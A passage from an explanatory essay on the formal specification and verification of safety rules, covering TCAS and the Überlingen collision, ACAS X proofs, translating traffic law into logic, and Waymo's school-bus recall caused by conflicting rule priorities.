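Checking the transitions two at a time is enough here, because if several apply at once, some pair of them must overlap. This differs from the narrow street described earlier, where three bans together left the car with no action.

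Heimdahl and Leveson's method works directly on the conditions, without having to simulate every sequence of events. It can also check a large specification in parts and combine the results. Heimdahl and Leveson used it to find real gaps and overlaps in TCAS requirements that experts had already reviewed.

They also got many false reports because their program treated comparisons between numbers as unrelated statements that could each be true or false. In the invented table, a program like this could report an overlap between the first two rows, because it does not rule out t being both above and below 35. Engineers then have to pick out the real errors by hand. A theorem prover, which can reason about arithmetic, can remove some of the false reports.

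### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes what happened on the Boeing in the last minute, and the journalist David Learmount reported what happened on the Tupolev.

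| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | | Controller orders a descent |
| 36 | TCAS advises "descend" | TCAS advises "climb" |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order |
| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS advised a climb. One crew member pointed out the advice, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

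The two TCAS devices had coordinated correctly, and if both crews had followed them, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's order was late, but it might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The two sets of instructions required the Tupolev to climb and descend at the same time. A completeness and consistency check of the TCAS requirements could not have found this conflict, because those requirements did not include the controller's instructions.

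Pilots therefore needed a rule about whom to obey. BFU described the international and national regulations on TCAS as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had left its procedures ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. BFU also blamed the Swiss air traffic service for tolerating the practice of one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

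### What changed afterwards

US crews already put TCAS advisories ahead of controllers' instructions, and ICAO now agrees, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, which is written for pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance that makes a crew responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft if it does not respond to an advisory. According to the same guidance, some conflicts between TCAS and air traffic procedures remain.

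Ground-proximity and wind-shear warnings take priority over TCAS and silence its voice alerts. TCAS also does not issue "descend" advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground.

Engineers also changed the reversal logic. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its advice to two coordinated aircraft, but it had a weakness when both were climbing or descending close together and only one pilot was following TCAS. In a near-collision in Japan in 2001, a pilot had manoeuvred against the advice. At Überlingen, the Boeing's device kept advising a faster descent while the Tupolev was also descending. Version 7.1 detects this "vertical chase" and allows further reversals.

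Engineers proposed the fix in 2004, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped evaluate it. The standard for version 7.1 followed in 2008, and the FAA expected the first units to be operating by 2010 or 2011. European airspace now requires this version, according to the reference article *TCAS II version 7.1*.

The same update replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old instruction always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots misunderstood it and did the opposite. The new one often requires a bigger change in vertical speed than necessary, but the FAA accepted this because pilots are less likely to misinterpret it.

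### ACAS X, which optimises its advice

People wrote the decision rules in TCAS II by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, the FAA's engineers specified what the system should avoid and had a computer work out the advice.

The designers of ACAS X began with the probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. They then set a large penalty for a near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each advisory also has a small penalty, because needless alerts disturb pilots. A program calculates the expected total penalty for every possible advisory in each situation, taking later advisories into account, and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

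Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 1. If an advisory would cut the risk of a near-collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 2 points with the advisory and 5 without it, so the system issues the advisory. If it would cut the risk from 0.05% to 0.01%, the expected penalty is 1.1 points with the advisory and 0.5 without it, so the system doesn't issue one.

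Like Goodall's formula for expected harm, this method always produces an answer, so completeness and consistency require almost no extra work. Establishing that the answers are correct is harder, because the table is too large for anyone to read through.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) tested a development version of ACAS X. For each advisory, they wrote a formula for its safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near-collision. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the advice in the system's table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

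With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advice was either provably safe or impossible to improve on at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, its advice failed the safety test although another advisory would have passed. The table gives rare situations as many points as common ones, so 2.3% is not the failure rate in flight.

One of these counterexamples is easy to check. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet in about 22 seconds. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither changes course, each covers about 1,111 feet vertically, and they pass with

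1,111 + 1,111 − 1,200 ≈ 1,022 feet

between them. But the table advises "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at a quarter of g climbs only another 155 feet, which leaves

1,111 + 155 − 1,200 ≈ 66 feet.

The advice turns a safe crossing into a near-collision unless a later advisory corrects it. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving it.

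ACAS X can change its advice every second, so many of the 15 billion cases were less serious than they looked. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore allowed one follow-up advisory. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly the pilot responded and how hard the aircraft accelerated. In these cases, the first advisory might leave the aircraft unable to avoid a collision when a better one would not have.

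They call this comparison a thorough test, not a verification of the table. Between grid points, ACAS X blends the neighbouring scores, and the blend can favour an advisory that is not the best at any of those points. The proofs also assume perfect sensing and only one other aircraft, flying in a straight line. ACAS X handles coordination and encounters with several aircraft mostly through adjustments it makes in flight, which the comparison left out. The 97.7% figure is therefore very weak evidence about conflicts among three or more aircraft.

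Later work dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make any move within set limits, including an unhelpful one. It proves that a pilot who starts in a safe region can always avoid a near-collision if the other aircraft's limits are tight enough. This condition is needed because no pilot can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. The model still includes only two aircraft.

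These proofs do not depend on a particular version of the table, so engineers can reuse the safe regions when the table changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X theorem to show how a proof for one version of a safety formula can carry over to a rewritten one. Proofs of this kind would benefit companies that often update the planners in their automated cars.

### Why the air is easier

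McCarthy expected obstacle avoidance to be much easier to program in the air, and the design of TCAS II supports that view. Its designers planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, while a busy junction may have that many road users within 50 metres. A resolution advisory normally comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, whereas the Waymo car in Santa Monica probably had little more than a second. Aircraft also have room above and below them, so TCAS only has to choose a vertical speed.

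Most of the aircraft that TCAS has to avoid reply to its signals, and many coordinate with it, whereas pedestrians and cyclists do neither. Airline pilots also train for these encounters. AeroSafety World (2011) reported that the FAA expects airlines to have pilots practise reversals and conflicts with several aircraft. Most drivers get no comparable practice, and neither do children crossing the road.

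Aviation also has a common specification for the logic, which all manufacturers of TCAS II follow. After the Überlingen collision, engineers could correct that one specification. Automated cars from different companies use different rule sets, so a correction to one company's cars does not fix the others.

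## Two teams translate the same Nevada traffic rules into logic

Automated cars from different companies have no common specification like the one for TCAS II, but Nevada and some other US states require them all to obey traffic law. Legislators wrote that law for human drivers, so each company has to turn it into a formal specification for its own software.

In 2022 two companies, Motional and Kontrol, published an experiment that shows how much this translation can vary. Working separately, each turned the same two Nevada rules into logic. One rule covers yielding at intersections, which calls for judgement, and the other covers turn signals and gives distances in feet. Both left a lot of room for interpretation, even though the turn-signal rule looks much easier to translate.

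The comparison covers only two teams and two rules, so it shows that competent engineers can read a law differently, but not how often they do. The companies also had a commercial interest in the subject. Motional ran an automated driving service in Nevada and was developing Rulebooks, which uses formal rules to compare possible trajectories. Kontrol was developing software that checks a car's driving against formal traffic rules, both in simulation and on the road.

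### One template, two approaches

The teams agreed on a template with three parts. For a speed limit, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent and source | Obey the posted limit, as the speed law requires |
| Scope | Any road with a legal speed limit |
| Formulation | v(t) ≤ vₘₐₓ(t) at all times t |

Here v is the car's speed and vₘₐₓ is the limit. The formulation can also measure how badly a car breaks the rule, for example by its speed above the limit. A car that cannot fully obey can then choose the smallest violation.

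The teams used similar mathematics for distances and times but interpreted the rules differently. Motional looked for the purpose of each rule and wrote formulas that served both the purpose and the wording, so its formulas were broader and stricter than a literal reading. Kontrol wrote narrow, very specific formulas that kept as close to the text as possible, and assumed that other sections of the law covered anything the text left out. Kontrol also wanted to check the rules while a car was driving, so it had to consider how fast the check would run and what information the car would have at the time.

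Both approaches are defensible. A lawyer can trace a literal formula back to the statute more easily, but the formula leaves a gap if no other section covers the missing part. A formula based on the statute's purpose is less likely to leave such gaps, but it may forbid driving that the law allows.

The companies listed the points on which readings of the two rules can differ. They did not compare their own two translations in detail because they thought a larger study might produce many more translations.

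### When a car has yielded

The statute (Nevada Legislature, 2024) requires a driver approaching an intersection to yield to a vehicle that has entered it from a different highway. If two vehicles enter at "approximately the same time", the driver on the left must yield. A programmer has to decide how close together the two entries must be to count as "approximately the same time", as at the Californian crossroads.

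A formula that copies the rule's wording exactly can also impose the duty to yield too late. Suppose a car is 10 metres from an intersection and doing 5 m/s, while a car on the other road is 24 metres away and doing 15 m/s. Neither has entered, so neither has to yield yet. The faster car enters after 1.6 seconds. By then the slower car is 2 metres from the intersection, and braking at a moderate 4 m/s², it needs 3.1 metres to stop. The formula therefore has to cover vehicles that are about to enter, which requires choosing how far ahead to look.

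The next choice is the size of the conflict area, the space that the yielding car must leave free. A strict reading makes it the whole intersection, while a lenient one includes only the patch where the two paths cross.

Suppose a northbound car enters an intersection 16 metres across at 8 m/s, and an eastbound car enters at the same speed 1.5 seconds later. Both are 4.5 metres long. Their paths overlap in a patch that lies 3 to 5 metres into the northbound car's route and 11 to 13 metres into the eastbound car's. Counting from when the northbound car enters, it clears the patch after 1.2 seconds and the whole intersection after 2.6 seconds. The eastbound car reaches the patch at 2.9 seconds, 1.7 seconds after the other car left it. Traffic engineers call this gap the post-encroachment time and use it to measure how close two vehicles came to colliding.

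| Reading of "yield" | Verdict on the eastbound car |
|---|---|
| Stay out until the other car has left the intersection | Violation: it entered 1.1 seconds too early |
| Reach the shared patch at least 1.5 seconds after the other car leaves it | Complies |
| Reach the shared patch at least 2 seconds after the other car leaves it | Violation |

The statute's wording does not settle which verdict is right. Karimi and Duggirala faced the same choice with California's rules and required a car to wait only if the other car's path overlapped its own lane.

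These verdicts use a complete record of the drive, but a car on the road has to predict what the other car will do. Braking at 4 m/s², the eastbound car needs 8 metres to stop, so it has to decide one second before it enters the shared patch whether to yield. If it predicts that the northbound car will keep its speed, the 1.5-second reading lets it go. But if the northbound car brakes at 6 m/s² from that moment, perhaps for a pedestrian, it stops with its tail just inside the patch. If the eastbound car made a more cautious prediction that allowed for such braking, it would have to yield.

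There is no standard way to predict a path, and many companies use proprietary methods. Two cars with identical formulas could therefore get different results on whether the same manoeuvre is legal, and a software update could change the result for a single car.

### "Reasonable safety"

Some nearby Nevada rules add the condition that a manoeuvre must be safe, but they do not define "safe". A driver joining a controlled-access highway, such as a motorway, must keep yielding to traffic that is an immediate hazard until they can proceed "with reasonable safety". The law on turning uses the same phrase.

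A developer could borrow a definition from a safety model such as Mobileye's. With the values used earlier for two cars at 20 m/s, an automated car with a response time of 0.5 seconds needs a gap of about 40 metres, and a human driver with a response time of 1.5 seconds needs about 73 metres. Joining the highway 50 metres behind another car would then be legal for the automated car and illegal for the human driver, although many people would say that all road users should follow the same rule. Using Mobileye's definition can also become circular at junctions, because who must brake in the model depends on who has priority.

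### Turn signals

Under the Nevada Legislature's signalling rule, a driver must signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet (30 metres) before a turn in a business or residential district, and for at least the last 300 feet (91 metres) elsewhere. The numbers are precise, but a program needs several things that the sentence does not supply:

- a definition of turning "from a direct course", which read literally could include following a bend or swerving round an obstacle
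- the point at which a turn begins
- a requirement that the signal match the direction of the turn
- map data showing which streets are in a business or residential district

The law also says that drivers must observe the rule regardless of the weather, which changes nothing in the formula.

The rule sets no maximum distance, so Kontrol's literal translation had none, while Motional took one from other sources. A car that left its indicator on for a mile before turning would satisfy Kontrol's formula and presumably violate Motional's.

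Checking the rule during a drive is harder than checking it afterwards. A monitor may have access to only a few seconds of the trajectory, but a car in a queue moving at 5 mph takes about 41 seconds to cover 300 feet. Keeping a running count of the distance since the signal came on would solve that problem. It would not help if the car changed its route 50 feet before a side street. The turn would not have been planned when the signal was due, so the monitor could detect the violation only in hindsight.

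The 100-foot signaling rule may be impossible to obey on a short block. Suppose a car turns right into a residential street and has to turn left 80 feet later. To signal left for 100 feet, it would have to start before the right turn, which would mislead other road users. If both turns were to the right, it could arguably comply by leaving the same signal on throughout. A human driver would signal for the 80 feet available, but a program that treated the rule as absolute would have to miss the turn.

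The signalling rule can also contradict another Nevada rule, which says that a vehicle must not travel more than 200 feet (61 metres) in a centre turn lane before turning left. This lane runs down the middle of some roads, and drivers from both directions use it. Let c be the distance that the car signals in the centre lane, and b the distance that it signals before moving into it. Outside business and residential districts, there are two ways to combine the rules:

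- If entering the lane and turning left are separate manoeuvres, only c counts towards the left turn. The car then needs c ≥ 300 and c ≤ 200, which is impossible.
- If they are one long move to the left, the car needs b + c ≥ 300 and c ≤ 200. It can comply by signalling for 100 feet before it enters the lane and 200 feet in it.

A consistency checker would find a contradiction in the first translation but not in the second. Both translate the same statute, so the result depends on what each translator took a manoeuvre to be.

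### German rules in temporal logic

Researchers have translated much more of Germany's traffic law, often using temporal logic. This is a family of logics with operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used it for roads with separate carriageways, such as motorways. They wrote each rule as a premise and a conclusion. For example, German law forbids drivers to speed up while another vehicle is overtaking them, which becomes

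□(overtaken ⇒ ¬speeding up).

The box means "always", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means that at every moment, if another vehicle is overtaking the car, the car is not speeding up.

Exceptions to a rule go into its premise. German drivers must keep right, but they may ignore this in dense traffic on a road with several lanes in their direction. The premise therefore has to include "traffic is not dense", and the translator has to define "dense". Esterle and colleagues found no figure that automated cars could use, so their definition counts the vehicles within a certain distance and leaves the distance and the required number of vehicles as parameters.

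German courts have settled some of these questions. The law requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes, and courts have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other. Earlier researchers had defined overtaking as changing lane, passing a vehicle and moving back, but the courts count passing alone as overtaking. A driver who stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower car in the left lane therefore breaks the ban on overtaking on the right only under the courts' definition.

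Translation also exposed a conflict in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way. But where a lane ends, the zip rule requires drivers in the next lane to let vehicles from it merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues consider these rules contradictory because the law does not make the zip rule an exception to the right of way. A merging driver may not force a way in, and after a crash the courts often divide the blame.

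### Whether a formula means what the law means

A program can prove that two formulas are equivalent or find a situation in which they conflict, but it cannot compare a formula with a legislature's intention, because that intention is not written in logic. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses both equivalence checks and model checking, which searches a system's possible behaviour for violations. It still describes the question of how to ensure that digital rules match the original intent as "both significant and unresolved."

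Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center call this the congruence problem. Their paper appears in a workshop volume edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. For a term s, let C(s) be the set of things that someone takes the term to cover. The lawyer's reading and the car's are congruent if

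C_lawyer(s) = C_car(s)

for every term they share. Suppose engineers train a car's sensing software to recognise vehicles using only pictures of road vehicles, while the lawyer's "vehicle" also includes trams. The car could then drive too close to a tram while obeying its distance formula perfectly.

Westhofen's team worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company on German motorway driving. They identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them; most of the rest define terms. About 69 of the 111 formalised rules (62%) were complete. The others relied on terms that the team could define only partly or not at all, and about half of those terms were vague legal concepts.

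The team handled vagueness by writing two formulas for each rule, one that detects clear compliance and one that detects clear violation. German law says a driver must "generally" keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The word "generally" allows exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or setting off again after waiting in traffic, and nobody can list them all. In one version, the violation formula applies only above 10 m/s and outside convoys. A car following too closely at 5 m/s therefore satisfies neither formula, and a person has to judge the case.

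This avoids forcing unclear cases into a yes or no, which suits a developer who reviews recorded drives but is less useful to a car that must act at once. When planning, the car could treat any action that doesn't clearly comply as forbidden, but it might then be too cautious to set off in a queue.

People can test a translation by checking its results on particular drives. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how a researcher named Bhuiyan tested a translation of Queensland's overtaking rules by simulating overtaking scenarios and having experts interpret the results. Such a test can expose a wrong formula, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to include. Westhofen and colleagues point out that there are too many test runs for a lawyer to judge each one, which is why they wanted formulas.

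The experts may also disagree. In 2021 the robotaxi company Cruise and the city of San Francisco disputed whether Cruise's cars could legally stop in certain places to pick up and drop off passengers. With a better logic, each side could have stated its reading of the law more precisely, but the logic could not have shown which reading was correct.

### Guided by rules, not governed by them

Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, argued in 2017 that legal rules should guide an automated car's driving but not govern it. Prakken found that Dutch traffic law has the features that make law hard to program, including exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and a reliance on common sense. He treated the law as one influence on good driving alongside social conventions, people's goals and common sense, which sometimes outweigh it. For example, a driver may edge past a red light to let an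 ambulance through.

This explains why a literal translation can produce bad driving even if every formula is accurate. The car on the 80-foot block should signal for as long as it can and then turn. But translation is still necessary, as Prakken also recognised. A car can only weigh a legal duty against something else if its software contains the duty. If "yield" has three possible meanings, the software must specify which one applies, whether it treats the rule as binding or as one consideration among others.

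Letting a company decide when other considerations outweigh the law is also risky, because it could describe any convenient violation as common sense. Requiring the company to state the rule formally, along with its reasons for departing from it, would at least give a regulator something to check.

### A digital highway code

The UK's Highway Code mixes law with advice on good driving. The British developer Five AI proposed a digital version for automated cars. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland thought this might be desirable but would be extremely difficult to produce. They later recommended a forum where governments and developers could discuss how to adapt the rules.

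*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) sketches how researchers might build such a code. It represents two junction rules as timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks and conditions on the moves between them. Under rule 170, a car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" and then to "on the junction". It may make the last move only if there is no potential collision, no pedestrian ahead and a large enough gap. The clock allows for the time these checks take. The size of a safe gap remains undefined because it depends on the road, the weather and the brakes.

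As a next step, they planned to run several rules together in a program that searches for conflicts. For example, the rule to stop at a red light may conflict with a green arrow that permits a turn. They had no results yet. They also noted that without some other instruction, a car might wait forever at a broken traffic light or a sign covered in graffiti.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, wanted people and cars to use the same text. They wrote junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert into the programming language Prolog. This makes the translation easier for a lawyer to check. The Highway Code uses "MUST" for legal duties and words such as "should" for most of its advice, so a translation has to distinguish duties from advice.

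Even when code is readable, a person must check that it expresses the intended rule. The paper discusses rule 171, which requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. Its sample code lets an ambulance, or a vehicle with a green light, enter a junction unless it must give way, but includes neither the stop line nor the gap. The sample is only an illustration from a larger program, but a computer would run it without reporting that it does not express rule 171.

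A later version, Sartor and Wyner's *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), comes close to Prakken's view. The car may break a rule if it has a reason, which it records. A separate program, acting as a police officer or judge, then decides whether the reason excuses the violation. Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody can list every exception, so they include a general condition for abnormal situations, which the car can invoke during a drive. This condition lets the logic cover unlisted exceptions, but somebody still has to decide which situations are abnormal.

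The projects on German law and on the Highway Code differ mainly in what they translate. Researchers working on German law concentrated on motorways, without pedestrians or cyclists in Esterle's case, and could use court rulings to fill in some numbers. Researchers working on the Highway Code began with junctions, where cars meet many kinds of road user and the Code often relies on a driver's judgement. Their smaller rule sets are therefore not evidence that their methods are worse.

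### Translation by language models

Translating laws by hand takes lawyers and engineers a long time, so researchers have tried using language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes TR2MTL, a system that translates rules from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into metric temporal logic, which can also express time limits such as "within three seconds". The researchers gave the model a few worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step. With GPT-4, the translation accuracy was 72.91%. If errors were independent, all the rules in a set of ten would be correct only about 4% of the time.

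GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much more capable, so a system built today would probably make fewer errors. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog in four stages, which could let a lawyer catch a mistake before it reaches the final code.

An accuracy figure also depends on how researchers score translations. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) describes one scoring method in detail, although it deals with requirements for groups of agents, not traffic law. A translation counts as correct if it exactly matches a reference formula or if a judge decides that it preserves the meaning. If a sentence has several readings that must all hold, the model has to produce all of them. The reported accuracy is the share of correct translations, averaged over several runs.

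The German rule about being overtaken shows why exact matching is not enough. "Always, if overtaken, not speeding up" and "never both overtaken and speeding up" mean the same thing, but an exact match would reject one of them. Exact matching could also accept a wrong translation. If "speeding up" means pressing the accelerator in the model's formula but gaining speed in the law, the formulas look identical but give different results for a car rolling downhill.

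Such scores also depend on who wrote the reference formula. A language model's translation of Nevada's signalling rule that left out a maximum distance would be marked correct against Kontrol's translation and incorrect against Motional's.

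## Waymo cars and stopped school buses, a conflict between two rules

Even if a company translates every traffic rule correctly, its cars may break one rule to follow another. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for school buses that were loading or unloading children, then drove past them. Waymo traced the problem to a conflict between staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of the way of buses.

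American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that swings out from the side. When a school bus has stopped with these signals on, Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped.

### The defect and the recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains what went wrong. Waymo had designed its cars to stay still for a school bus with its signals on, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

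In August 2025, a new software release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its signals on.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the new release |
| Mid-September | The release is in broad use |
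| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then carries on past the stop arm |
| 25 September to 14 November | Period of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Engineers find the cause while studying a rise in such cases |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
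| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed. After the update, the system no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. The update also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways. Waymo reported no collisions from the defect.

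### How the conflict stayed dormant

In simplified form, the cars had two rules:

- Stay stopped: if a school bus has its signals on, do not move.
- Keep clear: if the car is in the way of a priority vehicle, move on.

Some of Waymo's software is learned, so these rules may not exist as two lines in a program. But they fit the behaviour in the recall report, which suggests the following sequence:

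1. Before August, a car stopped for a loading bus. The system presumably expected the bus to remain where it was, so only the first rule applied.
2. The August release left both rules as they were and changed the predictions.
3. In some encounters, the new predictions implied that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. Now both rules applied, and the car could not obey both.
4. The system gave priority to moving, and the car passed the bus.

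The two rules had always conflicted, but the conflict had no effect until a change elsewhere in the software made both apply at once. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but those miles did not test the conflict because the cars had driven them with the old predictions. Before the cause was widely known, Philip Koopman argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the miles driven with earlier software had not predicted how safe the cars would be around school buses.

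Ordinary testing before the release could also have missed the problem. If the new predictions caused an error in one of every 1,000 school-bus encounters, a test of 100 encounters would miss it about 90% of the time. Engineers would need to test about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Waymo's cars have thousands of these encounters a week, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. With 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would commit about three violations a week.

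### What a review of the rules could have caught

Heimdahl and Leveson's consistency check for aircraft logic would have needed no test drives. Let A mean that a school bus has its signals on, and let B mean that the car is in the way of a priority vehicle. The two rules can conflict if

A ∧ B

can be true. A program that treated A and B as unrelated statements would report this overlap immediately, and an engineer would then have to decide whether it was a real problem or a false report.

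The car relies on a prediction of what the school bus will do. If the prediction is wrong, the car can calculate that A and B are both true, even though a bus with children climbing on board is not trying to leave and so nothing can be in its way. An engineer who thought only of the bus might therefore dismiss the reported conflict as false.

The two rules can also overlap when every prediction is right. If a car has stopped for a school bus and a city bus comes up behind it, the car is holding up a priority vehicle. A careful reviewer could have found this case from the wording of the rules alone. Putting "stay stopped" above "keep clear" would have resolved the conflict, and would also have protected the cars from the faulty predictions in August.

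A review could not have shown how often the conflict would occur, because that depends on the predictions and the traffic. The review would also have had to happen earlier. If a company reviews its rules only when somebody edits them, a release that changes the predictions will not trigger a review. The company would need to rerun its school-bus tests after every release, including tests in which another priority vehicle is waiting behind.

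### Rulebooks

A priority order determines which rule a car breaks when it cannot obey both. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) presented a general way to write one in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. nuTonomy's successor is Motional, the company from the Nevada translation experiment.

A rulebook consists of a set of rules and a ranking of them. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. The ranking can be partial, so two rules may be ranked one above the other, share a rank, or be left unranked relative to each other.

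To compare trajectories x and y, we look for rules on which y scores better than x. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if a higher-ranked rule makes up for each of these:

for every rule r with r(y) < r(x), there is a rule r′ above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is better.

For the school bus, let the score for "stay stopped" be the number of seconds the car spends driving past a bus with its signals on. Let the score for "keep clear" be the number of seconds it spends in the way of a priority vehicle. With numbers chosen for illustration, the car has these options:

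| Trajectory | "Stay stopped" score | "Keep clear" score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 |
| Drive on | 5 | 2 |

Driving on scores better under the "keep clear" rule and waiting scores better under "stay stopped", so the car's choice depends on which rule ranks higher and whether the car has detected the bus's signals.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| "Stay stopped" ranks higher | Waiting is better |
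| "Keep clear" ranks higher | Driving on is better |
| The rules are unranked | Neither is better |
| "Stay stopped" ranks higher, but the car misses the signals | Driving on is better |

Waymo's remedy in effect moved the cars from the second case to the first. With "stay stopped" ranked highest, a change in the predictions may alter the score for "keep clear", but it cannot make a car that recognises the signals drive on.

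Adding up penalties, as ACAS X does, gives less protection than ranking the rules. Suppose the car gets 10 penalty points for each second it drives past the bus and 1 for each second it is in the way. Waiting then totals 20 points and driving on totals 52, so the car waits. If the bus takes a minute to load, waiting totals 60 points and the car drives past the children, whereas under the ranking it would wait however long the bus took.

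That strictness is right for a city bus but may be wrong for an ambulance. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the same ranking keeps the car where it is, even if the car could creep past the school bus with no child nearby. The rulebook could include a separate rule for emergency vehicles, but that rule would have to be ranked against "stay stopped". Without a ranking between the two, the rulebook would not favour either trajectory. The software would then need another way to choose, and it might make a choice that nobody had thought about.

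A partial ranking is still useful, because a set of 20 rules has 190 pairs and the people writing the rules may have good reasons for ranking only some of them. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it. For example, ranking two unranked rules never reverses an earlier preference between trajectories. Neither does adding a new rule below all the others, because it matters only when the older rules don't decide between two trajectories. Adding a new rule at the top can reverse earlier preferences. If Waymo had added "keep clear" at the bottom of a rulebook that already contained "stay stopped", the August release would not have caused this defect.

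### Signals the car could not see

The last row of the table shows why a good ranking is not enough. If the car misses the signals, driving on gets a score of zero for "stay stopped", so the lower rule decides.

This may have happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, in the case that led NHTSA to open its first investigation. According to NHTSA, a Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The Autopian reports that Waymo told Reuters the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

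If so, the car failed to recognise the situation, and a better priority order could not have prevented that. But the car did have other evidence, because the bus's crossing control arm was out, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. A more cautious rule could require the car to treat any stopped school bus as loading until it can clearly see the signals.

The recall report's first known case happened on the same day, but neither document establishes whether it was the Atlanta one.

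### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix, another car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
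2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed, this time in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

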